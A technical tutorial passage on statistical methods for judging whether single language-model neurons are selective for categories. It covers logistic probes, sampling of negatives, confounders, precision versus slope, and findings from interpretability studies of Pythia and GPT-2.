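Negatives that closely resemble the positives are not enough alone to show that a neuron is selective. For compound words such as "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 passages that ended with the compound and 8,000 whose last two words matched the compound in only one position. Many neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases.

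For some LaTeX categories, the researchers combined both kinds of negatives. When they probed for numerators, half the negatives were tokens from denominators and half were random tokens.

### How many negatives?

Researchers often keep all the positives and only a random sample of the negatives. Medical researchers do the same in case-control studies, where they compare patients who have a disease with a sample of people who don't.

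Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, use Bayes' rule to show what this does to the probe. Suppose the researcher keeps each positive with probability k₁ and each negative with probability k₀, whatever its activation. Then

$$\text{log-odds in the sample} = \text{log-odds in the corpus} + \log\frac{k_1}{k_0}.$$

The added term is a constant, so it changes the intercept but not the slope. Prentice and Pyke (1979) showed in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* that the ordinary logistic fit also gives valid standard errors for the slope in such a sample. Breslow, Robins and Wellner (2000) point out in *On the semi-parametric efficiency of logistic regression under case-control sampling* that the original intercept can't be estimated from the sample alone. But a researcher who knows k₁ and k₀ can recover it by subtracting the constant from the fitted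 intercept.

In the running example, a balanced sample has all 500 digits and 500 of the 9,500 non-digits. The constant is log 19 ≈ 2.94, which gives a cut-off of 0.70, the same as with balanced class weights.

About 84% of digits and 16% of non-digits are above this cut-off, so its precision is 0.84 in the balanced sample but only 0.22 in the full corpus, which has 19 times as many non-digits. If R is the share of positives above the cut-off, F the share of negatives above it, and π the share of positives in the data,

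$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

In Gurnee and colleagues' study, positives made up 11% of the datasets for natural languages and 50% of those for gender. A probe with recall R = 0.84 and false positive rate F = 0.16 would have a precision of about 0.40 on the language datasets and 0.84 on the gender datasets, so precision is not comparable between them.

The mix also affects methods that count a neuron's strongest activations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which presents a language model trained mainly on Tamil, calls a neuron selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations are in Tamil-script passages. Half of the 6,000 passages were in Tamil script. If all passages were equally long and a neuron's strongest activations fell on them at random, it would have a 0.6% chance of passing. If only a third of the passages were in Tamil script, the chance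 would be 0.0025%. The model's developers found that 44% of active neurons passed, and they rightly describe this result as a property of the sampled corpus. As a baseline, they ran another model with random weights, and 2.5% of its neurons passed.

Dropping negatives makes the slope less certain. The standard error of the digit neuron's slope is 0.136 with all 10,000 tokens, about 0.17 with five non-digits per digit, and about 0.25 with one. Fitting a probe with one input takes very little time even on a million tokens, so keeping all the negatives is usually better unless storage is a problem.

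### When the ratio changes the slope

The result of Prentice and Pyke requires the log-odds to be a straight line in the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation can only be 0, 1 or 2, with these counts:

| Activation | Digits | Non-digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 7,600 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,880 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 |

The log-odds rise by only 0.7 as activation goes from 0 to 1, but by 5.2 from 1 to 2. The best-fitting slope is 2.19 on the full data and 1.56 in a balanced sample. As Fithian and Hastie explain, the fit gives the most weight to tokens whose probability is near one half, and balancing the classes changes which tokens those are. With one input, random sampling can't reverse the slope's sign in a large sample, because the sign depends only on which class has the higher mean activation.

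The researcher can recover the original slope by giving each sampled non-digit a weight of 19, the inverse of its sampling probability, although the estimate is then less precise. Fithian and Hastie propose a more efficient method, in which the researcher fits a rough probe and then keeps each token with a probability equal to that probe's error on it. This removes most non-digits with low activations and tends to keep non-digits that look like digits. The researcher then fits a second probe to the remaining tokens and adds the rough probe's coefficients to the new ones.

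If the straight-line model is correct, and the rough probe is good and was fitted on separate data, this method's estimate has twice the variance of the full fit. For the digit neuron, the method would keep about 640 tokens and give a standard error of about 0.19, compared with 0.25 from a balanced sample of 1,000 tokens.

### Rare features among many negatives

Even with a large random sample of negatives, a probe can score well on a neuron that activates mostly outside the category. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of papers from arXiv, a scientific preprint website. But when they counted the neuron's activations instead of comparing the two classes' distributions, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

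Suppose a corpus of a million tokens includes 2,000 tokens from paper titles and 3,000 from section titles, and a neuron fires on all 5,000 and nothing else. Its precision for paper titles is 40%. If a researcher combines the 2,000 paper-title tokens with 2,000 random negatives, only about six of the negatives will come from section titles, so the neuron's precision in the probe's dataset will be about 99.7%.

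Section titles make up only 0.3% of the negatives, so they hardly affect the negatives' average activation or a histogram of their activations. Weighting can't fix this if the sample contains too few titles. The researcher has to run the model over the full corpus, count the neuron's firings, and read a random sample of the firings on tokens outside the category.

### What else differs between digits and other tokens?

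A confounder is a property that is related to both the category and the neuron's activation, and so can create an association between them. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons in the OPT models that respond to such properties. In one layer of the smallest model, ten neurons fired only in certain ranges of positions, whatever the text, and together they covered every position. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that detected particular tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "title" and "Title", with and without a leading space. Others detected sequences of two or three tokens.

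The table lists confounders that could affect a probe for digits.

| Property | How it could create a difference | Negatives that control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Random tokens include many commas and words such as "the", which are commoner than any digit | Non-digits about as common as digits |
| Position | Letters and press releases often have a date near the top | Non-digits at similar positions |
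| Capitalisation | Digits have no capital letters, but many words do | Symbols and lower-case words |
| Leading space | Digits inside a number have no space before them, but most words do | Non-digits with the same spacing |
| Previous token | Digits often follow "$", a decimal point or another digit | Non-digits after the same token |
| Document type | Tax guides contain many digits | Non-digits from the same document |

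Voita and colleagues also found that, for many neurons, the marker at the beginning of a text accounted for most activations. They excluded it from their search for token detectors, and it makes sense to exclude it from a probe's dataset too.

Some datasets control for document type. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used 100,000 Wikipedia tokens for each language, so a neuron that responds to encyclopedia articles in general would not look selective for French. The comparison does not show how French neurons respond to novels or computer code.

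### Matched negatives

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 tokens come from financial documents, including 300 of the 500 digits. A neuron fires on 90% of digits and 60% of non-digits in financial documents, and on 40% of digits and 10% of non-digits elsewhere. In both document types, the odds that a token is a digit are six times as high when the neuron fires as when it does not.

Over all tokens, however, the odds ratio is about 10, because financial documents contain more digits and the neuron also fires more often in them. A neuron that did not respond to digits but fired on 60% of financial tokens and 10% of others would still have an odds ratio of about 2.9.

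To match on document type, the researcher pairs each digit with a non-digit from the same type of document. The negatives then include 300 tokens from financial documents and 200 from others, just like the positives. This removes the difference in document type, but the analysis still has to account for the matching.

| Analysis | Odds ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, ignoring document type | 10.0 | 2.30 |
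| Matched tokens, ignoring document type | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Either dataset, with document type as a second input | 6.0 | 1.79 |

The slope fitted to the matched data is too low if the researcher ignores document type. The same problem occurs in epidemiology, where *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that ignoring individual matching usually biases the odds ratio towards 1. In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, matching greatly reduced the bias from a confounder, and adjusting for the confounder after matching removed almost all of it.

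With closer matches, such as two tokens from the same document, the researcher can use conditional logistic regression. It takes each pair as given and asks which token is the positive. If the activations in pair j are $a_{j1}$ on the positive and $a_{j0}$ on the negative, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell_c(\beta) = -\sum_j \log\left(1+e^{-\beta(a_{j1}-a_{j0})}\right).$$

The regression has no intercept, and anything that adds the same amount to both activations in a pair cancels out. For an on/off neuron, only pairs in which it fires on exactly one of the two tokens affect the slope. In the example above, the neuron would fire only on the digit in about 180 of the 500 pairs and only on the non-digit in about 30, which gives the correct odds ratio of 180/30 = 6.

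Researchers can also match negatives to positives too closely. If both tokens in nearly every pair have the same activation, very few pairs provide any information. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of risk factors for childhood diarrhoea, calls this overmatching when the matching variable is not a strong confounder.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the feature of interest. For past-tense verbs, a researcher could compare the activation on "read" in "Last week they read" and "Each week they read". The token is the same and its position should be too, so neither can explain a difference in activation. The change has to come before "read" because a neuron's activation in these left-to-right language models can't depend on later words.

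*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* applied this idea to Qwen3 without training a probe. It used pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences from two existing test sets, recorded every neuron's activation on the last token, and scored how reliably each neuron distinguished the sentences in each pair. Average scores for grammar and word forms were highest in early layers, while those for conceptual understanding were highest in middle and late layers.

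Minimal pairs are good for ruling out confounders, but they cover very little text. A neuron could distinguish past from present in every pair and still fire on the word "last" in a recipe. In the example above, the neuron could also be responding to "last" rather than to the tense, so the researcher needs pairs that mark the past in several ways.

### Adding covariates

When good matches are scarce, the researcher can keep all the tokens and add the confounders to the regression as further inputs, known as covariates:

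$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \gamma_1 c_1 + \dots + \gamma_k c_k.$$

Here $c_1$ might be the logarithm of the token's frequency and $c_2$ its position. The coefficient β₁ is the change in log-odds for one more unit of activation among tokens with the same frequency, position and other covariates. This interpretation assumes that the covariates enter the model in the right form. If the neuron fires only in the middle of a document, a linear term for position won't correct for that pattern, and separate terms for ranges of positions would work better.

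The probe's accuracy no longer measures the neuron's selectivity, since the covariates might predict digits well by themselves. To see what the neuron adds, the researcher can fit the model with and without the activation and compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test.

Covariates can also remove the feature the researcher wants to study. In a probe for French text, a covariate for words such as "le" and "dans" would remove much of what makes the text French.

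Adding a covariate can change the slope even if the covariate is not a confounder. In the next example, half the tokens in the corpus have a leading space, and the neuron fires on 10% of tokens with a leading space and 10% of those without. Leading spaces are therefore unrelated to the neuron's activity, although they help predict digits.

| Tokens | Share of digits when silent | Share of digits when firing | Odds ratio |
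|---|---|---|---|
| No leading space | 4.8% | 71.4% | 50 |
| Leading space | 0.2% | 9.1% | 50 |
| All | 2.5% | 40.3% | 26.5 |

The slope is log 26.5 ≈ 3.28 without the covariate and log 50 ≈ 3.91 with it. Both are correct, but the first compares all firing tokens with all silent ones, while the second compares firing and silent tokens that have the same spacing. The percentages in the bottom row are averages of the two above, but odds ratios don't average this way because odds are a nonlinear function of probability (statisticians call this non-collapsibility).

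The effect can be much larger. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) give an example with random treatment, and therefore no confounding, where the odds ratio is 10 at every value of a covariate but only about 1.6 overall. To get the overall odds ratio from a fitted model, a researcher can predict every token's probability at each of two activations, average the predictions at each activation, and compute the odds ratio from the two averages.

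For this reason, Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, warns against treating a change in the odds ratio as proof of confounding. He also shows that the effect is small when the outcome is rare, even if the researcher samples equal numbers of positives and negatives at random. But he notes that the odds can be high in some subgroups even when they are low overall. A good detector creates such a subgroup. Only about 6% of the tokens in the table are digits, but 71% of firing tokens with no leading space are.

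With more than one input, the sampling ratio can reverse the sign of a slope. Fithian and Hastie give the example of a hypothetical disease: eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else. A regression on oatmeal and family history, without an interaction term, gives oatmeal a coefficient of 1.4 in the full population and −0.83 in a balanced sample. A researcher who adds covariates to a probe should therefore check whether the neuron's slope changes with the values of those covariates, for example by fitting separate probes to financial and other documents.

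### A design for the digit category

To test the digit neuron, a researcher can fit three probes with the same positives, the single digits from "0" to "9", and different negatives:

- **Random tokens:** all non-digits in the corpus, or a random sample of them.
- **Other numerals and number words:** tokens such as "1997", "VII" and "seven". The rule must also decide on ambiguous cases, such as "one" in "one of them".
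- **Matched tokens:** for each digit, a non-digit whose frequency is within a factor of two and whose position is within ten tokens. The fit includes frequency and position as covariates.

The next table gives invented slopes for three neurons, with the AUC in brackets. All three have a mean activation of 1.2 on digits and a within-class standard deviation of 0.5. Most of the digits in this corpus are in dates at the top of documents. For simplicity, the figures leave out the covariates' effect on the slope.

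| Neuron responds to | Random tokens | Other numerals and number words | Matched tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4.0 (0.92) | 3.6 (0.90) | 3.8 (0.91) |
| Numbers in any form | 4.0 (0.92) | 0.4 (0.56) | 3.8 (0.91) |
| The start of a document | 4.0 (0.92) | 3.6 (0.90) | 0.2 (0.53) |

The comparison with random tokens can't distinguish between these neurons. The slope is much lower for the number neuron when the negatives are other numerals and number words, and for the document-start neuron when the negatives are matched tokens.

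Fitting one probe to all the negatives would hide these differences. If 100 of the 9,500 non-digits were numerals or number words, the number neuron's high activation on them would raise the average for all negatives by only about 0.01. The researcher should report the three slopes and AUCs separately. The intercepts and precisions are not comparable across the datasets, because each has a different ratio of positives to negatives.

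The researcher then records the neuron's activation over the whole corpus and reads a random sample of the non-digits on which it is most active. If many are month names, the researcher fits a fourth probe to new documents, with month names as the negatives.

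## Does a large, significant coefficient show that the neuron is selective?

It does not. A neuron can have a steep slope and a tiny p-value even though most of its firings are outside the category. Suppose an on/off neuron, whose activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, gives these counts on the 10,000 tokens of the running example:

| | Digits | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 450 | 475 | 925 |
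| Silent | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |

The odds that a token is a digit are 450 to 475 when the neuron fires and 50 to 9,025 when it is silent. The first odds are 171 times the second, so β = log 171 ≈ 5.14. The standard error is 0.156, which gives z ≈ 33.

Yet 475 of the 925 firings, or 51%, are on tokens that aren't digits. The regression can't show what those tokens are, because they all have the label 0. They may be scattered at random, or they may all belong to one unrelated category. Suppose the corpus has 500 names of musical instruments, and all 475 of these firings are on them. A probe for instruments would then give a slope of 5.95 (z ≈ 28), which is steeper than the slope for digits. A researcher who tested only one of the two categories might therefore conclude that the neuron is selective for that category.

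The fitted probe is also useless as a classifier at the usual cut-off of 50%. When the neuron fires, the predicted probability of a digit is 450/925, or 48.6%, so the probe labels every token "not a digit". Its accuracy is 95%, the same as it would be without the neuron as an input.

### Two conditional probabilities

Let R be the probability that the neuron fires on a digit (its recall) and F the probability that it fires on any other token. For an on/off neuron, the slope depends only on these two numbers:

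$$\beta = \log\frac{R}{1-R} - \log\frac{F}{1-F}.$$

Here R = 0.9 and F = 0.05. The null hypothesis β = 0 means that R = F, so the p-value shows only that the two rates differ.

Both rates are probabilities of firing given the category. A claim of selectivity also concerns the reverse, the probability of the category given that the neuron fires, which is its precision. By the earlier formula, it also depends on the share of digits in the corpus, which is 5% here:

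$$P(\text{digit}\mid\text{fires}) = \frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9 + 0.95\times 0.05} \approx 0.486.$$

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% produces many false alarms, because there are 19 other tokens for every digit. If the category were rarer, the same rates would give a much worse detector. In a million tokens with only 1,000 digits, the neuron would fire on 900 digits and 49,950 other tokens. Its slope would still be 5.14, but its precision would be 1.8%.

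The neuron's precision depends on the intercept α as well as the slope β, so a researcher who reports only the slope and its p-value leaves out information needed to calculate it. In the first corpus, α = log(50/9,025) ≈ −5.20, so the log-odds when the neuron fires are α + β ≈ −0.05, which corresponds to the precision of 48.6%. In the second corpus, α ≈ −9.16 and α + β ≈ −4.02, which corresponds to a precision of 1.8%.

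### Compound-word neurons

The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found with their probes for 21 compound words are an example of this problem. One of them, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, fired on many unrelated phrases when the researchers recorded it on 300 million tokens of varied text. Besides "prime factors", for example, it responded to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". These unrelated phrases could not have lowered its score on the probe's dataset, because every negative example there contained "prime" or "factors".

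Looking only at the strongest activations would also have been misleading. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who saw only those examples would probably have taken the neuron for a detector of one German word.

A neuron like this can still carry useful information about a compound. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fired on "social security" but mostly not on phrases with just one of the two words. Each also fired on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

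This works because the three neurons mostly fire on different unrelated tokens. If each fired on 1% of unrelated tokens, independently of the others, all three would fire together on only one in a million. This arrangement suits phrases well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Each neuron's coefficient correctly shows that the neuron helps to identify "social security", but the neuron isn't selective for that phrase.

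### Too narrow or too wide?

Precision and recall can suggest how to correct a category. If recall is high and precision is low, the neuron may respond to something broader than the category. If precision is high and recall is low, it may respond to only part of the category.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues used a probe for passive verbs and found a neuron (number 8,915 in layer 8) with high recall and low precision. It fired on all the passive verbs, such as "written" in "the letter was written by hand". But it also fired on neighbouring prepositions, such as "by", and on participles that describe a noun, as in "a letter written by hand", so the category "passive verbs" was too narrow to describe what the neuron responded to.

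A probe for verbs identified neuron 7,566 in layer 9, which had high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or certain participles, so "verbs" was too broad a category for it. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical class, and Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's features will follow familiar human categories.

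Low precision doesn't always mean the category is too narrow. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, but the other phrases they fired on were unrelated, so no sensible broader category would have covered them. Low precision can also come from overlapping activations, as it did for the running example's original digit neuron with balanced class weights. Gurnee and colleagues also used balanced class weights.

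A researcher can tell these cases apart by reading a random sample of the firings outside the category. Suppose the 475 other firings in the opening example were all on numbers in other forms, such as "1997" and "seven", and the neuron missed only 25 such tokens. For the wider category of numbers, its precision would be 100% and its recall 92.5% (925 out of 1,000). If the 475 firings were instead on musical instruments, the researcher should call the neuron polysemantic rather than invent a category of "digits and instruments".

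### Three neurons with the same slope

Other measures can distinguish neurons that have the same coefficient. The next table compares the opening example with two more on/off neurons on the same 10,000 tokens. Each column heading gives how many times the neuron fired on digits, then on other tokens.

| Measure | 50 / 6 | 450 / 475 | 495 / 3,483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 5.17 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Precision | 89% | 49% | 12% |
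| Recall | 10% | 90% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Average precision | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Variance explained | 8% | 41% | 8% |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The slopes are nearly equal, but precision ranges from 89% to 12%. The neuron with 50 firings on digits misses most digits, but when it fires, the token is usually a digit. The neuron with 495 fires on nearly every digit, but also on more than a third of all other tokens.

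For an on/off neuron, the mean difference is R − F and the AUC is (1 + R − F)/2. Like the slope, neither depends on how common digits are. Both are far higher for the 495 / 3,483 neuron than for the 50 / 6 neuron, although 88% of the first neuron's firings are false alarms.

F1, average precision and correlation depend on the share of digits, and all three give low scores to both neurons. But the scores don't show which neuron fires too rarely and which fires too often, so it is best to report precision and recall separately.

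To compute average precision, a researcher ranks the tokens from highest to lowest activation, notes the precision at each positive, and averages these values. On a large sample, an unrelated neuron scores close to the share of positives, which is 0.05 here. *Psychological Concept Neurons* used this measure on 60 questionnaire statements about five personality traits and, for one analysis, took the 1,000 top-scoring units for each trait. A place in the top 1,000 would not by itself show that a unit is selective, because the ranking is relative to the other units.

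Different measures often find the same neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for ranking the dimensions of BERT and two similar models. One method used the mean difference, and others used the weights of penalised classifiers. For parts of speech in BERT, the mean difference agreed best with the other methods. Its top choices had an average overlap of 0.27 with theirs, where identical sets score 1 and a random selection scored 0.02. But agreement between methods is weak evidence of selectivity, because the methods may share the same false positives.

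Fan and colleagues also show why a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that a method chose the right neurons. A classifier trained on 100 randomly chosen dimensions of BERT reached 92% accuracy on parts of speech, while one trained on the 100 dimensions chosen by the best method reached 98%.

### Tests of the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a category describes a neuron. They took neurons paired with a fitting category and made the labels worse in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they changed a random half of the positives to negatives, which made the category too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they changed random negatives to positives until the number of positives doubled, which made the category too wide. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests.

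They put all the measures on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on eight groups of units from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that fired exactly when the category was present.

The next table gives the share of neurons whose score fell in one of the eight groups, the output units of GPT-2 small for common tokens. The last column gives the overall result. (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the category as a prediction of the neuron's firing, so their "recall" is called precision here, and their "precision" is called recall.)

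| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 99% | 100% | Passed |
| Correlation | 97% | 100% | Passed |
| Average precision | 98% | 100% | Inconclusive |
| Precision | 98% | 0% | Failed extra labels |
| Recall | 47% | 100% | Failed missing labels |
| AUC | 34% | 100% | Failed missing labels |
| Mean difference | 50% | 100% | Failed missing labels |
| Accuracy | 1% | 17% | Failed both |

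The five measures that passed were F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (which always ranks neurons in the same order as F1) and a version of average precision in which the neuron and the category swap roles. Ordinary average precision failed only in simulations where the category covered almost half the inputs. In those simulations, doubling the labels made nearly every input positive, so any ranking would have scored close to 1.

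Recall failed the test that removes half the positive labels. A neuron that fires on exactly the right tokens still fires on every remaining positive, so its recall stays at 100%. Precision failed the test that adds positive labels, because every token the neuron fires on is still a positive and its precision stays at 100%.

Most of the other failures came from rare categories. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 1,000 positives in a million tokens, and the researcher deletes half the positive labels. The neuron now has 500 false positives, but these are only 0.05% of the 999,500 negatives, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. In the simulations, AUC passed the missing-labels test when the category covered at least 1% of inputs, but failed when it covered 0.1% or less.

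Since real categories may not be wrong at random, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image model, using real subclasses and superclasses from a dictionary of word meanings. The results were similar, and the five measures that had passed before passed again.

In another experiment, they used units with a known function and checked how consistently each measure ranked the correct category above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest on average, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1, 0.76 for AUC and 0.70 for the mean difference. Most of the units were output units, and the researchers caution that hidden neurons may behave differently. They also recommend correlation over cosine similarity, which performed much worse when they added 1 to every activation.

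A reliable measure must pass both tests, but a measure that passes both may still be unreliable. A neuron could also score high on all 18 measures without affecting the model's output. Ablating the neuron would test whether it has an effect.

### How the coefficient would do

Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test the logistic coefficient, but we can work out what would happen. Let p be the probability that a token with a given activation is positive. Deleting half the positive labels at random reduces it to p/2, so the new log-odds are

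$$\log\frac{p/2}{1-p/2} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log 2 + \log\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}.$$

When p is small, the last term is close to zero. The log-odds then fall by about log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every activation, which lowers the intercept and leaves the slope almost unchanged.

In the corpus of a million tokens with 1,000 digits, removing the label from half the digits would lower the intercept from −9.16 to −9.85 but would barely change the slope, from 5.14 to 5.13. Precision would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%. If digits are rare, a neuron that responds equally to all of them would therefore have nearly the same slope for "odd digits" as for "digits".

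The slope changes more when the neuron's firing makes the category likely. In the opening example, p is 0.486 when the neuron fires, and deleting half the labels would lower the slope from 5.14 to 4.76. The result would still be highly significant (z ≈ 22), although precision would fall from 49% to 24%.

Extra labels have a much larger effect. Doubling the number of positives in the opening example would lower the slope to about 2.84, because the neuron would be silent on most of the new positives. Like AUC and the mean difference, the coefficient therefore falls clearly when a category is too wide but may hardly change when it is too narrow.

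If a neuron fires on exactly the right tokens, separation makes the slope infinite, and it stays infinite when labels are missing or extra labels are added. With Firth's penalty, the slope falls in both cases. If the neuron fires on 500 of 10,000 tokens, the slope falls from 16.8 to 9.9 with missing labels and to 9.8 with extra ones.

The score statistic ranks neurons better than the slope does. On a fixed set of tokens, it ranks them by the size of their correlation, a measure that passed both tests. A researcher who keeps every neuron with p < 0.05 discards this ranking.

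### Screening and adjustment

The coefficient and its test are still useful for finding candidates. The score statistic needs only a few sums for each neuron, so a researcher can compute it for every neuron in a model in one pass over the corpus. Gurnee and colleagues recommend probing as a quick way to locate relevant neurons, and using the mean difference when speed matters most. They note that a labelled dataset can be reused on other models, unless the feature depends on the tokenizer. But they say that strong conclusions require a closer study of the neurons a probe finds.

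No single threshold for the slope can replace measuring a neuron's precision and recall, because the slope required depends on how common the category is. For an on/off neuron with 90% recall, 90% precision requires a slope of about 7.4 if digits are 5% of tokens, but about 11.4 if they are 0.1%. It is better to use the test to shortlist neurons, then measure each one's precision and recall on the full corpus.

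The slope is also easy to adjust for covariates such as position or word frequency. Precision and AUC cannot be adjusted as directly, so a researcher would have to compute them separately for groups of similar tokens, and some groups may contain very few positives.

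## What have single-neuron tests found in real models, and do the neurons matter?

The main studies of single neurons judged them by F1, variance explained, AUC or mutual information rather than by a logistic coefficient and its p-value. Some also changed the neurons' activations to measure the effect on the model's output. The studies found a few neurons that detect a category very well, but such neurons can have very little effect on what the model predicts.

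### Context neurons in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 categories in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They expected the cleanest neurons to be those for context, meaning a property that all the tokens in a passage share, such as their language. Knowing the language helps to predict nearly every token, so interference from other features would worsen predictions throughout the passage, and avoiding this may justify dedicating a whole neuron to the language.

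Besides the neurons for French and for the programming language Go, probing also identified one for US patents. The Go neuron is number 3,108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron activates on it only when the surrounding code is in Go. As in a minimal pair, the token itself can't explain the difference. The result also suggests that the neuron's function could be to help later layers distinguish between the meanings of an ambiguous token.

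The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments. Gurnee and colleagues think that each of these neurons probably responds to a single feature, but they say this is extremely difficult to prove because a rare second feature could easily be missed. If that feature occurs once in a million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it. They therefore recommend looking at the French neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text where French should be rare.

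A model can represent a category even when every neuron gets a low score for it. The researchers also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a model could represent living female soccer players with those two neurons and a third for soccer. Suppose half the soccer players in a dataset are women and 70% of each gender are alive. The soccer neuron would then have 100% recall for living female soccer players but only 35% precision.

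The best neuron for a category in a larger model isn't always a better detector than the best one in a smaller model. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but the number used for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some simple text properties, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons. One explanation is that larger models split a category into parts. A large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet, rather than one for all capital letters, and each would have low recall for capital letters in general.

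### Neurons that recur across models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* started by comparing five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, without using any categories. For each neuron in one model, the researchers found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. To get the excess correlation, they subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an average excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

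They then ran several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of a neuron's variance the labels for one category explained. Many of the recurring neurons had a clear interpretation. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a neuron that responds most to the letter by itself and somewhat less to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to negation, medical text, or a comma in the previous token.

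A researcher who labels only the current token could easily misinterpret the comma neuron. Words such as "and" and "but" often follow commas, so a probe for conjunctions would probably have a positive slope, although the neuron doesn't respond to conjunctions as such.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for recurring neurons in language models from four families, with up to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of similarly sized models from different families on the same 10 million or so tokens, and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other if each was the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number didn't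 grow steadily with size.

With α = 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many recurring ones, so their share would be about a fifth as large. The GPT-2 study also found a smaller share in the larger model, but the number was smaller too. About 1,530 neurons passed its threshold in GPT-2 small (4.16% of 36,864), compared with 1,253 in GPT-2 medium. This is only weak evidence against the trend, because the two studies defined recurrence differently and GPT-2 small was an outlier in other ways too.

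Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by a competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance $w_r$ of the feature with rank r is proportional to $r^{-b}$, with b > 1. Let $s_r$ be the ratio of signal to interference in the neuron that represents this feature best. They assume that training maximises

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

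where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean neuron even cleaner brings little benefit. The solution is

$$1+s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{b} \text{ for } r<r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/b}.$$

A larger network therefore has clean neurons for more features, but those neurons make up a smaller share of its total. Features that already had clean neurons get cleaner ones. An exponent of α = 0.6 corresponds to b ≈ 1.7. This explanation fits the counts, but the researchers have not derived it from how networks learn.

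They then tested whether recurring neurons become more selective as models get larger. In language models, they compared each neuron's output weight vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities, which is high if a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The average rose with model size for the recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the others. However, high kurtosis doesn't show that a neuron responds to only a few tokens, because it could fire on many unrelated inputs and promote the same word each time.

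Their best evidence about what a neuron responds to comes from using a single neuron in Pythia 6.9B to find JavaScript in a collection of code in several languages. They scored every function by the neuron's activations and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the collection's JavaScript part. They did the same with a non-recurring neuron that had also activated on JavaScript in general text. They then trained a GPT-2 model on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower values mean better predictions.

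| How the functions were chosen | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-recurring neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Recurring neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The recurring neuron was almost as good as the true labels. The other neuron seems to respond to web programming in general and to languages similar to JavaScript, so its F1 was barely better than chance. If the negative examples had been ordinary prose, both neurons would probably have looked selective for JavaScript.

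### Permutation tests in a tabular model

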